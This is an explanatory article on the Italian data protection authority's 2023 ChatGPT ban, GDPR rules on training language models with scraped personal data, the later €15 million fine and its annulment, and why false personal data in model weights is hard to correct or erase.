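# Matt Burgess on ChatGPT, GDPR and generative AI's privacy problems

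## What did Matt Burgess report about ChatGPT, and why did Italy block it?

Matt Burgess, a London-based journalist, covers information security, privacy and European data regulation for WIRED, the American technology magazine. WIRED published his article *ChatGPT Has a Big Privacy Problem* on 4 April 2023. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI had blocked users there. The order raised the question of whether the law allowed companies to build chatbots by copying huge amounts of text from the web, a good deal of it about real people. That question mattered well beyond Italy, and no European regulator had settled it in the spring of 2023.

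Burgess became a senior writer on WIRED's security desk in October 2021, according to Ahmed (2021), in *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*. He had already worked for the magazine as staff writer, senior editor and deputy digital editor. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Matt Burgess*, a short profile, lists his journalism degree from the University of Sheffield. Before the ChatGPT story broke, he had also written *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a 208-page introduction for general readers that explains machine learning and covers hacking, discrimination and misuse by governments.

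### How personal data gets into a language model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a statistical model that writes an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of example text, including any people's names it contains.

OpenAI told the Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), that its training text came from the public internet, from datasets licensed from other companies, and from ChatGPT's users and the trainers OpenAI hired. The decision that closed the Italian case, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), includes these answers. More than 99 per cent of the text for the first and largest stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive that its operators fill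 by web scraping, the automated copying of large numbers of web pages. OpenAI used users' conversations later, during fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts how the model responds.

OpenAI said it left some material out of the training data, including sites that hold large volumes of personal data and social media posts that only registered users can see. But it told the Garante that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand people's questions. The training data could therefore include information about people who had never used ChatGPT. The Garante put the number of monthly users in Italy at 1.8 million in March 2023, but considered that the training data could concern the entire Italian population.

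### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the EU's law on personal data. It defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including information that is already public. A newspaper article about a shopkeeper contains personal data, and so does a copy of the article in a training set.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest doesn't require consent, but the company must need the data for its purpose, and people's rights must not outweigh that purpose. Most of the six don't apply to a company that scrapes the web to train a chatbot. It has no contract with the people whose data it collects, for example,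 and no legal duty to train the chatbot. It can rely only on consent, which is hard to collect from millions of strangers, or on legitimate interest.

People also have the right to be told how a company uses their data. They can ask the company to correct inaccurate data (the right to rectification) or, with exceptions, to delete their data (the right to erasure). If the company relies on legitimate interest, they can oppose the use (the right to object).

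Each country has a data protection authority that enforces the GDPR. It can order a company to change or stop a practice, and for serious breaches it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI in early 2023, the higher limit was €20 million. In *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*, Meyer (2023) cited company documents that projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022, 4 per cent of which is less than $1.2 million.

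Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a company with an office in the EU normally deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could act on its own. The GDPR still applied because OpenAI offered its service to people in the EU.

Few people expected a regulator to act fast. WIRED had reported in May 2022 that regulators were struggling to deal quickly with complaints against the largest technology companies. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, summarized that report in *Groups cite GDPR ‘enforcement gap,’ regulators say law is working well*, which also gives the regulators' response that enforcement was working and improving.

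### The April 2023 article

Tech Wire Asia (2023) passed on the main points of WIRED's reporting two days after the article came out. France, Germany and Ireland had asked the Garante for more information about its findings. And Tobias Judin, head of international work at Norway's data protection authority, had told WIRED that there might be a significant issue if a company's business model had "just been to scrape the internet for whatever you could find". (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.)

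Judin also questioned whether anyone can lawfully use an AI tool if the company that built it may have collected its training data unlawfully. A fine on OpenAI would not settle that question for a bank or hospital using the model in its own services. Judin thought that AI development up to then "could potentially have a massive shortcoming". Burgess was reporting the conditional views of one regulator, whose authority was not running the case.

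### The bug and the ban

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug unrelated to training showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have shown strangers the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It traced the bug to an open-source software library, fixed it the same day and wrote to everyone it thought might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy.

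OpenAI did not write to the Garante, which learned of the bug from the press. OpenAI had notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 23 March because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, and by its own account it assumed that the DPC would pass the news on.

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order temporarily limiting OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. The Garante announced the order the next day, and its full board ratified it on 8 April. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings behind the order.

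The first problem was that OpenAI's privacy policy did not disclose to users or anyone else that the company trained models on personal data from the web. The policy was available only in English and covered the data of people who used the service.

The Garante said in its press release that there appeared to be no legal basis for "the massive collection and processing of personal data" for training. Verlag Dr. Otto Schmidt reprinted the release as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023).

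The Garante also cited inaccuracy. Its tests had shown that ChatGPT's output did not always match the facts, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Meyer called this a novel legal hurdle for systems that regularly make things up.

The last finding was that OpenAI did not check users' ages, though its terms set a minimum of 13. A child could therefore get answers wholly unsuited to their age.

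The bug gave the Garante a reason to look into ChatGPT, but all four of the Garante's objections were to how OpenAI had built and launched the product, and would have applied even if the software had never failed.

OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. It said it believed it already complied with the GDPR. It also said it tried to limit the personal data in its training text, since its models were meant to learn about the world, not about "private individuals". It nonetheless disabled ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March, promised refunds to Italians who had bought ChatGPT Plus that month and paused their renewals. Meyer noted that it was unclear whether the Garante also wanted ChatGPT to stop giving out information about Italians, which may itself count as using their data.

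### Nine conditions

Within days of the ban, on 5 April, OpenAI's executives met the Garante's board by video. The company then wrote to offer cooperation and ask for the ban to be lifted. In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven of nine conditions. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met them.

| | What the Garante required | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
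|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public notice explaining training to everyone whose data it uses, including non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2 | A tool for objecting to the use of data obtained from third parties, open to non-users | 30 April | Added an online form for people in Europe |
| 3 | A tool for correcting false output about a person or, where that is technically impossible, erasing the data | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and said research on correction was continuing |
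| 4 | A link to the notice that people see before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| 5 | Consent or legitimate interest, in place of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | A tool for users to object to training on their data, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
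| 7 | An age gate that relies on the age people enter | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| 8 | A plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Sent options in May and picked an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| 9 | An information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and advertisements without that agreement |

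ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. OpenAI said of its Italian users, "We are excited to welcome them back", in a statement published by Fortune (2023). The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that the Garante acknowledged the progress but kept its inquiry open.

Some of the conditions visibly changed the product. The notice was new, at least for non-users, and so was their means of objecting. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante stepped in. The form for users was less of a change. OpenAI said users had been able to keep their conversations out of training by writing to customer support since the launch in November 2022, and through an online form since February 2023.

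OpenAI also added an age gate, but it was weaker than the one the Garante had ordered, which was meant to exclude everyone under 18. OpenAI's version excluded children under 13 and admitted teenagers who confirmed that a parent had agreed, but it did not verify the ages users gave. Proper checks were to come later under condition 8. Yoti would estimate a user's age from a selfie or check an identity document or credit card, and send only the result to OpenAI.

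The Garante let OpenAI choose legitimate interest as its legal basis without accepting that the choice was valid. In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), it expressly kept the power to examine the point later. Condition 5 covered only the data of ChatGPT's users. For text scraped from the web, the Garante demanded a notice and a way to object, but left the legal basis for the scraping unresolved. Accuracy also stayed in dispute, because OpenAI could not promise to correct the model and sometimes had to block its output about a person instead. OpenAI set itself up in Ireland in February 2024, and the Garante later passed the questions of legal basis and accuracy to the DPC under the one-stop-shop.

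The information campaign went worst. OpenAI offered an interview in *La Repubblica* with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, along with advertisements in two newspapers, a web page and a proposed video. The Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding, but the Garante held in its 2024 decision that the company had disobeyed an order. That finding was among the grounds for a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

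### Was the ban an overreaction?

In ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*, Andy Patel, a researcher at the security company WithSecure, said that Italy had cut itself off from perhaps the most important tool of its generation, and that individual organisations should decide what their staff type into a chatbot. His second point was about protecting company secrets, whereas the Garante objected that OpenAI had taken people's data without telling them. Erick Galinkin of the security firm Rapid7 argued that bans push companies towards secrecy and concentrate power in the largest ones. He wanted companies to be more open about what data they collect and how they train their models, which the Garante's first condition partly addressed.

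The legal objection is harder to dismiss. In a 2 April message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, Carlo Blengino pointed out that the president had issued the order alone, citing special urgency without explaining it. By then, ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months.

The block was also incomplete. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of programmers' output during the ban, reports that programmers had several ways round it and that rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard stayed available in Italy, as did GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. This weakens Patel's description of Italy as cut off. It also means the ban protected people less than the headlines suggested, and it did not remove anyone's data from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

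Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) defends the Garante, crediting its ban with a privacy notice, an opt-out and age checks within weeks, and argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. That is a little too strong, because OpenAI had already started some of the paperwork before the ban. It drafted an assessment of its legal basis in February 2023 and revised its privacy policy on 14 March. But the record supports the Garante on the objection form for non-users and the age gate, which OpenAI lacked when the order arrived and had in place four weeks later.

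## Was it lawful to train ChatGPT on scraped personal data, and who can decide?

When the Garante let ChatGPT back into Italy in April 2023, it left open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using text scraped from the web. The question was still open in the summer of 2026. The Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, partly for failing to choose a legal basis in time, but left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest was valid. A court in Rome then annulled the fine because it thought Ireland should have handled the whole case.

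### Why consent doesn't work for scraped text

Suppose a woman wrote on a public forum in 2009, under her own name, about losing her job. To rely on consent, OpenAI would have to find her, explain what it wanted to do with her post and get a clear yes, since silence doesn't count as consent under the GDPR. The email address on her forum account may no longer work. If the post names her former boss, OpenAI would have to ask him too, and either could withdraw consent after training.

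The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali summarized OpenAI's defence in its November 2024 decision. OpenAI mentioned the practical difficulty of getting consent and pointed to regulators' guidance that accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

National authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the Board how legitimate interest applies to AI, noting that the authorities had no common position. The Board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It gave general guidance and did not judge OpenAI or any other company.

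First, the company needs an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example, so OpenAI would probably pass this step.

The next step is necessity, which means that using the data must serve the interest and that there must be no less intrusive way to do it. Authorities should look closely at how much personal data the company uses. OpenAI doesn't need this one woman's post, so its argument has to be about web text as a whole, and it rests on the claim that a model can't do without some personal information. That claim is convincing for the names of presidents and novelists but less so for hers, because a model could learn as much about how people describe losing a job from the same post with her name removed, although no filter catches every name.

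OpenAI also told the Garante that it removed duplicates from its data, so that the model learned only from information that appeared several times on the web. This was supposed to protect ordinary people. The description is odd because deduplication normally means deleting repeated copies, which would leave a post that appears only once in the data.

The last step weighs the company's interest against the person's rights, and the result depends heavily on what she could reasonably expect. The forum was public, which helps OpenAI's case. But she had no relationship with the company, and she was writing for other forum members thirteen years before ChatGPT existed. The EDPB also asks whether people know their data is online, and she may have forgotten the post. The Garante thought people who had never used ChatGPT had practically no expectation that OpenAI would train on their data. In OpenAI's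 favor, one post among billions does her little harm unless the model repeats it with her name attached.

Extra safeguards can improve a company's position only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The Board's examples, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, include limits on scraping and an unconditional opt-out. An opt-out would help the woman only if she knew that OpenAI might have her post. If she had written about an illness, stricter rules on health data would also apply. The Garante thought the training data had probably included sensitive information of that kind.

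The authorities have come closest to applying this test to ChatGPT in a report by a taskforce that the EDPB set up in April 2023. The report, published in May 2024, offered only "preliminary views", as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes. According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, OpenAI was relying on legitimate interest for scraping, and the authorities stressed that this required a careful balance.

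Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes a more demanding passage, which calls for measures to "delete or anonymise personal data" collected by scraping before training starts. Read strictly, this asks for something OpenAI had told the Garante it could not do. The national investigations were still running, and the taskforce did not rule on whether OpenAI's safeguards were enough.

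### What the Garante decided

OpenAI's main defence was that the GDPR had not applied when it collected the data. It had trained GPT-3, an earlier model, in the United States, when it had no EU office and offered nothing to people in the EU. It said it had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, without expecting a mass-market product. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU started using ChatGPT as a service. OpenAI and its lawyers began writing up the legal basis on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February.

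The Garante rejected the argument about discovery. The GDPR applies when a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had shown that intent by putting a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world. The GDPR therefore applied from the day of the launch. OpenAI had no document identifying a legal basis for training at that point, and the February draft came twelve weeks too late. Because the GDPR requires companies to be able to prove that they comply, the lack of proof was itself a breach.

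The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before the launch. It expressly declined to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid choice, which it treated as a continuing matter for the DPC. Some summaries, including Cross-Border Data Forum's, describe the finding more broadly, saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis.

The Garante also dated the breach to ChatGPT's launch. In its view, the GDPR did not yet apply to OpenAI when the company scraped text for the models behind the first version of ChatGPT. It did not explain what this meant for a forum post that OpenAI had copied before the launch and still held.

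The fine came to €15 million, in three parts:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before launch, inadequate privacy information and no age checks | €9 million |
| Running the 2023 information campaign without the Garante's agreement | €5.68 million |
| Not reporting the March 2023 bug to the Garante | €320,000 |

OpenAI was fined almost eighteen times as much for the botched information campaign as for the unreported bug. The total fine was about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. The legal maximum was 4 per cent, or about €38 million.

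OpenAI had argued that it was a small research organisation with limited resources. The Garante answered that a lack of resources does not excuse a breach, and called the company's negligence serious. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers.

### Why a court in Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the entire decision. OpenAI had raised ten grounds, according to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026). The judge accepted the first, that the Garante had no power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine, which included objections about legal basis, privacy information, age checks and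 the size of the fine.

The one-stop-shop gives a company's cross-border cases to a single lead authority, but the GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that sets up an EU establishment during a case. Under a July 2019 EDPB opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The Garante and OpenAI both relied on that opinion but read it differently.

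The bug shows how much the question of who could decide depended on dates. It occurred on 20 March 2023, and OpenAI had 72 hours, until 23 March, to report it. OpenAI notified the DPC in Ireland on 23 March, the day before it formed OpenAI Ireland. On 26 January 2024 the Garante opened the case that led to the fine. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the group's EU establishment on 15 February, and the Garante decided on the fine on 2 November.

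The Garante considered the failure to report complete on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI had no EU establishment and every national authority could act in its own country. It therefore kept the breaches it considered complete and sent Ireland's DPC only those it considered continuing. The judge instead looked at the date of the decision, November 2024, when the DPC had been the lead authority for more than eight months. The Garante had been entitled to open the case in January, but in her view it should have handed all of it over in February.

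The Garante argued that the 2019 opinion covered only continuing breaches. The judge replied that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which does not exclude other kinds.

Her broader argument was that a rule that depends on whether a breach is complete or continuing would undermine legal certainty. The difference isn't always clear, so companies and authorities would be unsure who is in charge. A court might have to examine the breach before it could say whether the authority had the power to act. Several authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as happened here. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish. The judge added that other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

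The Garante's decision gives her some support. The Garante dated the breach over privacy information to a single day, 30 November 2022, but when it set the fine, it said the same breach had lasted four months. OpenAI could hardly have predicted which description the Garante would use to decide who had jurisdiction.

### Could the early breaches now have no regulator?

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, think the ruling is wrong. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the judge explained how the Garante lost jurisdiction over the case but not how the DPC could gain jurisdiction over all of it. The DPC's role depends on OpenAI's Irish establishment, which didn't exist until after the breaches at issue had ended. The DPC may therefore be unable to punish those breaches, in which case no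 one could.

They use DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to show where this could lead. A dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because it has no office in the EU. If it opened one, and the local regulator recognised the office a month before another authority fined the company, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other case that had not reached a final decision. The new lead authority might then find that it had no power over anything DeepSeek did before the office opened.

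The objection is serious, and it is strongest for the unreported bug, because the deadline passed the day before OpenAI Ireland existed. But Christakis and Monga present the gap only as a possibility, and it has an answer. Under the 2019 opinion, a pending case moves from one authority to another, which is supposed to continue it. If the opinion is enough to end the Garante's jurisdiction, it is arguably enough to give jurisdiction to the DPC. However, the judge herself treated the opinion as guidance, and guidance can't give a regulator a power that the GDPR doesn't. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

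A company could not escape simply by registering a name in Dublin. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the establishment must carry on real activity through stable arrangements. Final decisions stand, and authorities can still take urgent temporary measures. An authority that decides quickly is therefore less affected by the ruling, but the Garante took nineteen months to move from its ban to its fine.

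The record also does not show that OpenAI manipulated which regulator had jurisdiction. It formed the Irish company six days before the ban and ten months before the Garante opened the penalty case.

### Who might still decide

The Garante was one of several authorities that opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum lists others in Spain, France, Poland and several German states. The French authority had received at least five complaints, and the Polish case began when Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained about false biographical details. Shortly after news of the Italian fine broke, an official from another country said on a call that their authority's decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon.

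It never did. By March 2026 no other European authority, the DPC included, had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

The DPC is the obvious candidate to rule on legitimate interest, since the Garante sent it the file for that purpose. It has already got Meta and X to change their plans without a fine, but its critics doubt that it will go further. The privacy group noyb, cited by PPC Land, calculated that only 0.6 per cent of the fines issued against major companies had been collected. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because companies have challenged billions of euros of those fines in court.

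The Garante may also try to restore its decision. In March 2026 it said it could not assess an appeal until it had the court's reasons, which came out on 28 May. As of June, it could still appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court. If it won there, a court would presumably have to consider the nine remaining grounds, including the one on legal basis. But on that ground the Garante could at most restore its finding that OpenAI chose a legal basis too late.

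Legislators could change the test before any regulator applies it to ChatGPT. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which PPC Land says would create new legitimate interest grounds for AI training and redefine personal data. An express rule in favour of training would make it easier for a company to justify using the forum post, and a narrower definition of personal data could put some scraped text outside the GDPR. The package was still a proposal in June 2026.

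The EDPB is also preparing more guidance. An EDPB presentation (2025) lists guidelines on web scraping and a task force on enforcement against generative AI.

### Using a model that may have broken the law in training

Businesses have had to decide whether to use ChatGPT without waiting for a ruling on its training data. In 2023, Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority asked whether they could use it lawfully if OpenAI had collected that data unlawfully. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion partly answers his question. The answer depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data.

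If a bank uses another company's model and the model still contains personal data, the bank has to make its own checks. Authorities should ask whether it appropriately assessed how the developer trained the model, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to people from the bank's use, the more thorough the assessment should be. The opinion does not ban the bank from using a model that was trained unlawfully.

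When a developer runs its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the EDPB says authorities must decide case by case whether training and running the model serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects later processing.

The clearest case is a developer that trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful. Authorities can still respond to the unlawful training with fines, temporary limits or orders to erase the unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

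A bank that assessed ChatGPT in early 2025 would have had to take the Garante's decision into account. A Rome court has since annulled that decision, but the bank can take little reassurance from the judgment, because the judge never considered whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

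## Can people have their data corrected or erased from a language model?

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT giving the wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI told him this was impossible, according to the complaint described in Fortune (2024). The GDPR's right to rectification works well when a company can find a wrong entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. OpenAI can block a person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and keep some of them out of future training, but it says it can't remove them from a model it has already trained.

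### From a database row to billions of weights

In an ordinary customer database, Schrems's birthday would be stored in one row. An employee could look up his name and overwrite the date, and every later search would return the corrected date.

A language model holds what it learns from its training text in weights, the numbers behind its predictions, rather than in rows like a database. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, uses the name Mia Müller, which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the weights until "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would complete the German word for effort. Likewise, ChatGPT gives a particular birthday because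 the tokens for that date score as likely after a question about Schrems.

OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it can't simply reverse training because a model has billions of weights, and each adjustment to them depends on all the earlier ones. The influence of a single web page therefore spreads through the model, and OpenAI has no record of which page changed which weight. Its explanation appears in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and applies Canadian law, not the GDPR.

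If the training text contains little about Schrems's birthday, the model can still produce a plausible but false date. The wrong date may therefore not come from any page, in which case there is no source to delete.

Personal data can also sit outside the weights, and what OpenAI says it can do depends on the place:

| Where the data sits | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Training set | Searches for verified details, such as an email address, and filters them out of future training |
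| Weights | Cannot remove one person's data |
| Stored chats | Deletes them within 30 days if the user deletes the account or turns off chat history, with some exceptions; keeps chats selected for training for up to three years, detached from the account and filtered for identifiers |
| Outputs | Tries to correct false details, or blocks them, if it can tie them to the person who asked |

### What would fix a wrong birth date?

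Suppose a fan page gave the wrong birthday for Schrems and OpenAI included the page in its training data. Deleting the page from that data would leave the current model unchanged. The next model wouldn't learn the mistake from that page, but it could still learn it from any other sites that repeated it.

OpenAI would also have to find the page. Its training set isn't indexed by person, and the company searches only for details it can link to one individual, such as an email address or phone number. A fan page probably contains neither. If the person has a common name, OpenAI will say only whether the name appears in the data. OpenAI has since built a filter that masks private details before training, but the company still keeps the unfiltered text.

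Filtering the output works much faster. OpenAI puts a verified detail, such as the person's name, on a blocklist, and software checks users' questions and ChatGPT's answers for it. Blocking Schrems's name would remove the wrong birthday, but also everything true that ChatGPT could say about him, which is a poor outcome for someone in public life. OpenAI has more recently developed a narrower block that can suppress one detail about a public figure. That would suit him better, but it still wouldn't supply the right date, and the weights that produce the wrong one would remain.

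OpenAI may try fine-tuning the model on examples with the right date before it blocks anything. This is the only change to the model itself that aims at correction. Fine-tuning makes the right date more likely but doesn't rule out the wrong one, which could return when someone words the question differently. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts accepted that OpenAI may find it "almost impossible" to guarantee that an error never comes back.

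Retraining from scratch without the fan page is the most thorough form of erasure, because the page never influences the new weights. But it would require a complete training run for one birthday, and the new model might still guess the date wrong. In practice, companies erase data this way in bulk, when they replace their models. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and trained its current models with the new filter. Anyone whose details were in the old models had to wait for that replacement.

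Machine unlearning is a cheaper way to try to get the same result. Developers adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information doubts that anyone can adjust specific weights without risking the whole model. It cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which changing one internal feature made a chatbot steer every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. But Anthropic had turned that feature up on purpose. The experiment showed that researchers could locate a concept inside a model, which is mildly encouraging for unlearning, though removing one fact cleanly is much harder.

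OpenAI says it can't currently train a model in reverse to delete information. Even if it could, it would have trouble proving that the deletion had worked. A model that no longer answers "When was Max Schrems born?" might still include him in a list of people who share the wrong birthday. Schrems wants ChatGPT to stop giving a false date, but unlearning only removes information, so a model without the fan page's influence could invent another.

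### What OpenAI offers now

When ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, OpenAI had a form people could use to object to the processing of their data or ask for its erasure, but it was still researching how to correct data. OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that by November it was using fine-tuning to correct errors where it could. It had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures.

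By the time of the Canadian report in May 2026, OpenAI had a fuller procedure. People can send a request through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. For a correction, OpenAI asks for links to the chats and enough detail to show that the information is wrong. It then checks that the information relates to the person asking, tests whether the model produces it, and decides case by case.

Public figures have a weaker claim to deletion. OpenAI generally treats someone with a Wikipedia page as a public figure and tends to refuse to remove information that is part of their public persona. Schrems couldn't expect OpenAI to remove his campaigning from ChatGPT's answers, but it's less clear whether he could expect it to remove his birthday.

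The identity check is the weakest part of the procedure. If OpenAI can't tie a statement uniquely to the person complaining, it won't correct or block the statement. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators no figures on how often this happens. Someone with a common name whom ChatGPT confuses with a namesake may badly need a correction and have little chance of getting one.

OpenAI can also respond to a correction request without changing the model's weights, by prompting ChatGPT to search the web whenever someone asks about that person. This should work for Schrems if reliable sites have his birthday right. It helps much less if the person is private and has nothing accurate about them online.

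Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their data in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal office found OpenAI's newer measures adequate and called those parts of the complaint "conditionally resolved". Alberta and British Columbia left the complaint as a whole unresolved because of consent for scraping, not correction or deletion. The OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) also lists promises that OpenAI had to keep within six months, including testing whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' children.

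Errors about people have become rarer. OpenAI had never measured how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about individuals. For a later model, GPT-5-Thinking, it reported a rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) of 3.7 per cent in biographies written without web access and 1 per cent with it. Those biographies were of notable people, whom the web covers best. A lower error rate also doesn't give people who are still affected a better way to get a correction.

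### Complaints in Poland, Austria and Norway

Lukasz Olejnik, the security researcher behind the Polish case, complained in August 2023 after ChatGPT got the title and date of one of his papers wrong and credited him with others he hadn't written. OpenAI did not correct the errors as he had asked, according to the Polish authority's statement in Moody's *Poland Opens GDPR Investigation into ChatGPT and OpenAI amid Mounting Privacy Concerns*. He also could not find out what data about him ChatGPT was processing.

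In *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, Newman (2025) reported in May that the authority's president expected a decision within weeks. By March 2026 the authority had not published one. If it rules against OpenAI, the company can argue, as it did successfully in Rome, that the case belongs to Ireland.

Schrems's complaint has already gone to the DPC. noyb filed it in Austria on 29 April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was that person. He also objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what data had led to the false birth date or where that data came from. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried conciliation. In September 2024 it decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling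 units. The complaint was still pending around December 2025.

noyb's later case shows how much more serious a false output can be. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. None of this was true, but ChatGPT had the number and sex of his children and his home town right. Those details would give anyone who knew him a reason to believe the rest.

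noyb filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025, by which time OpenAI had updated its model to correct the false claim. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning might make the story less likely to return, but it could not guarantee that ChatGPT would never invent another. The DPC had become the lead authority by the end of June, and the case was still pending in about January 2026.

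Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed one complaint about a person's data in OpenAI's training set without ruling on it. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. The person was unhappy with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority, which sent the case to the DPC.

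In October 2024, OpenAI supplied a copy of the data it held and information about its training. The complainant replied that their data still wasn't easy to access, and objected to its use in training. OpenAI said it had searched the training set for their verified email address and found nothing, but that such a search couldn't find everything about them. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

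The DPC asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied. When it heard nothing more, it treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. OpenAI made the complainant a promise about future models but changed nothing in the existing ones. If the only verified detail was the email address, the promise may not have covered much, since OpenAI had just said that the address wasn't in the data. The case didn't answer Schrems's question, because the complainant hadn't asked for correction or erasure.

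### Does the model itself contain personal data?

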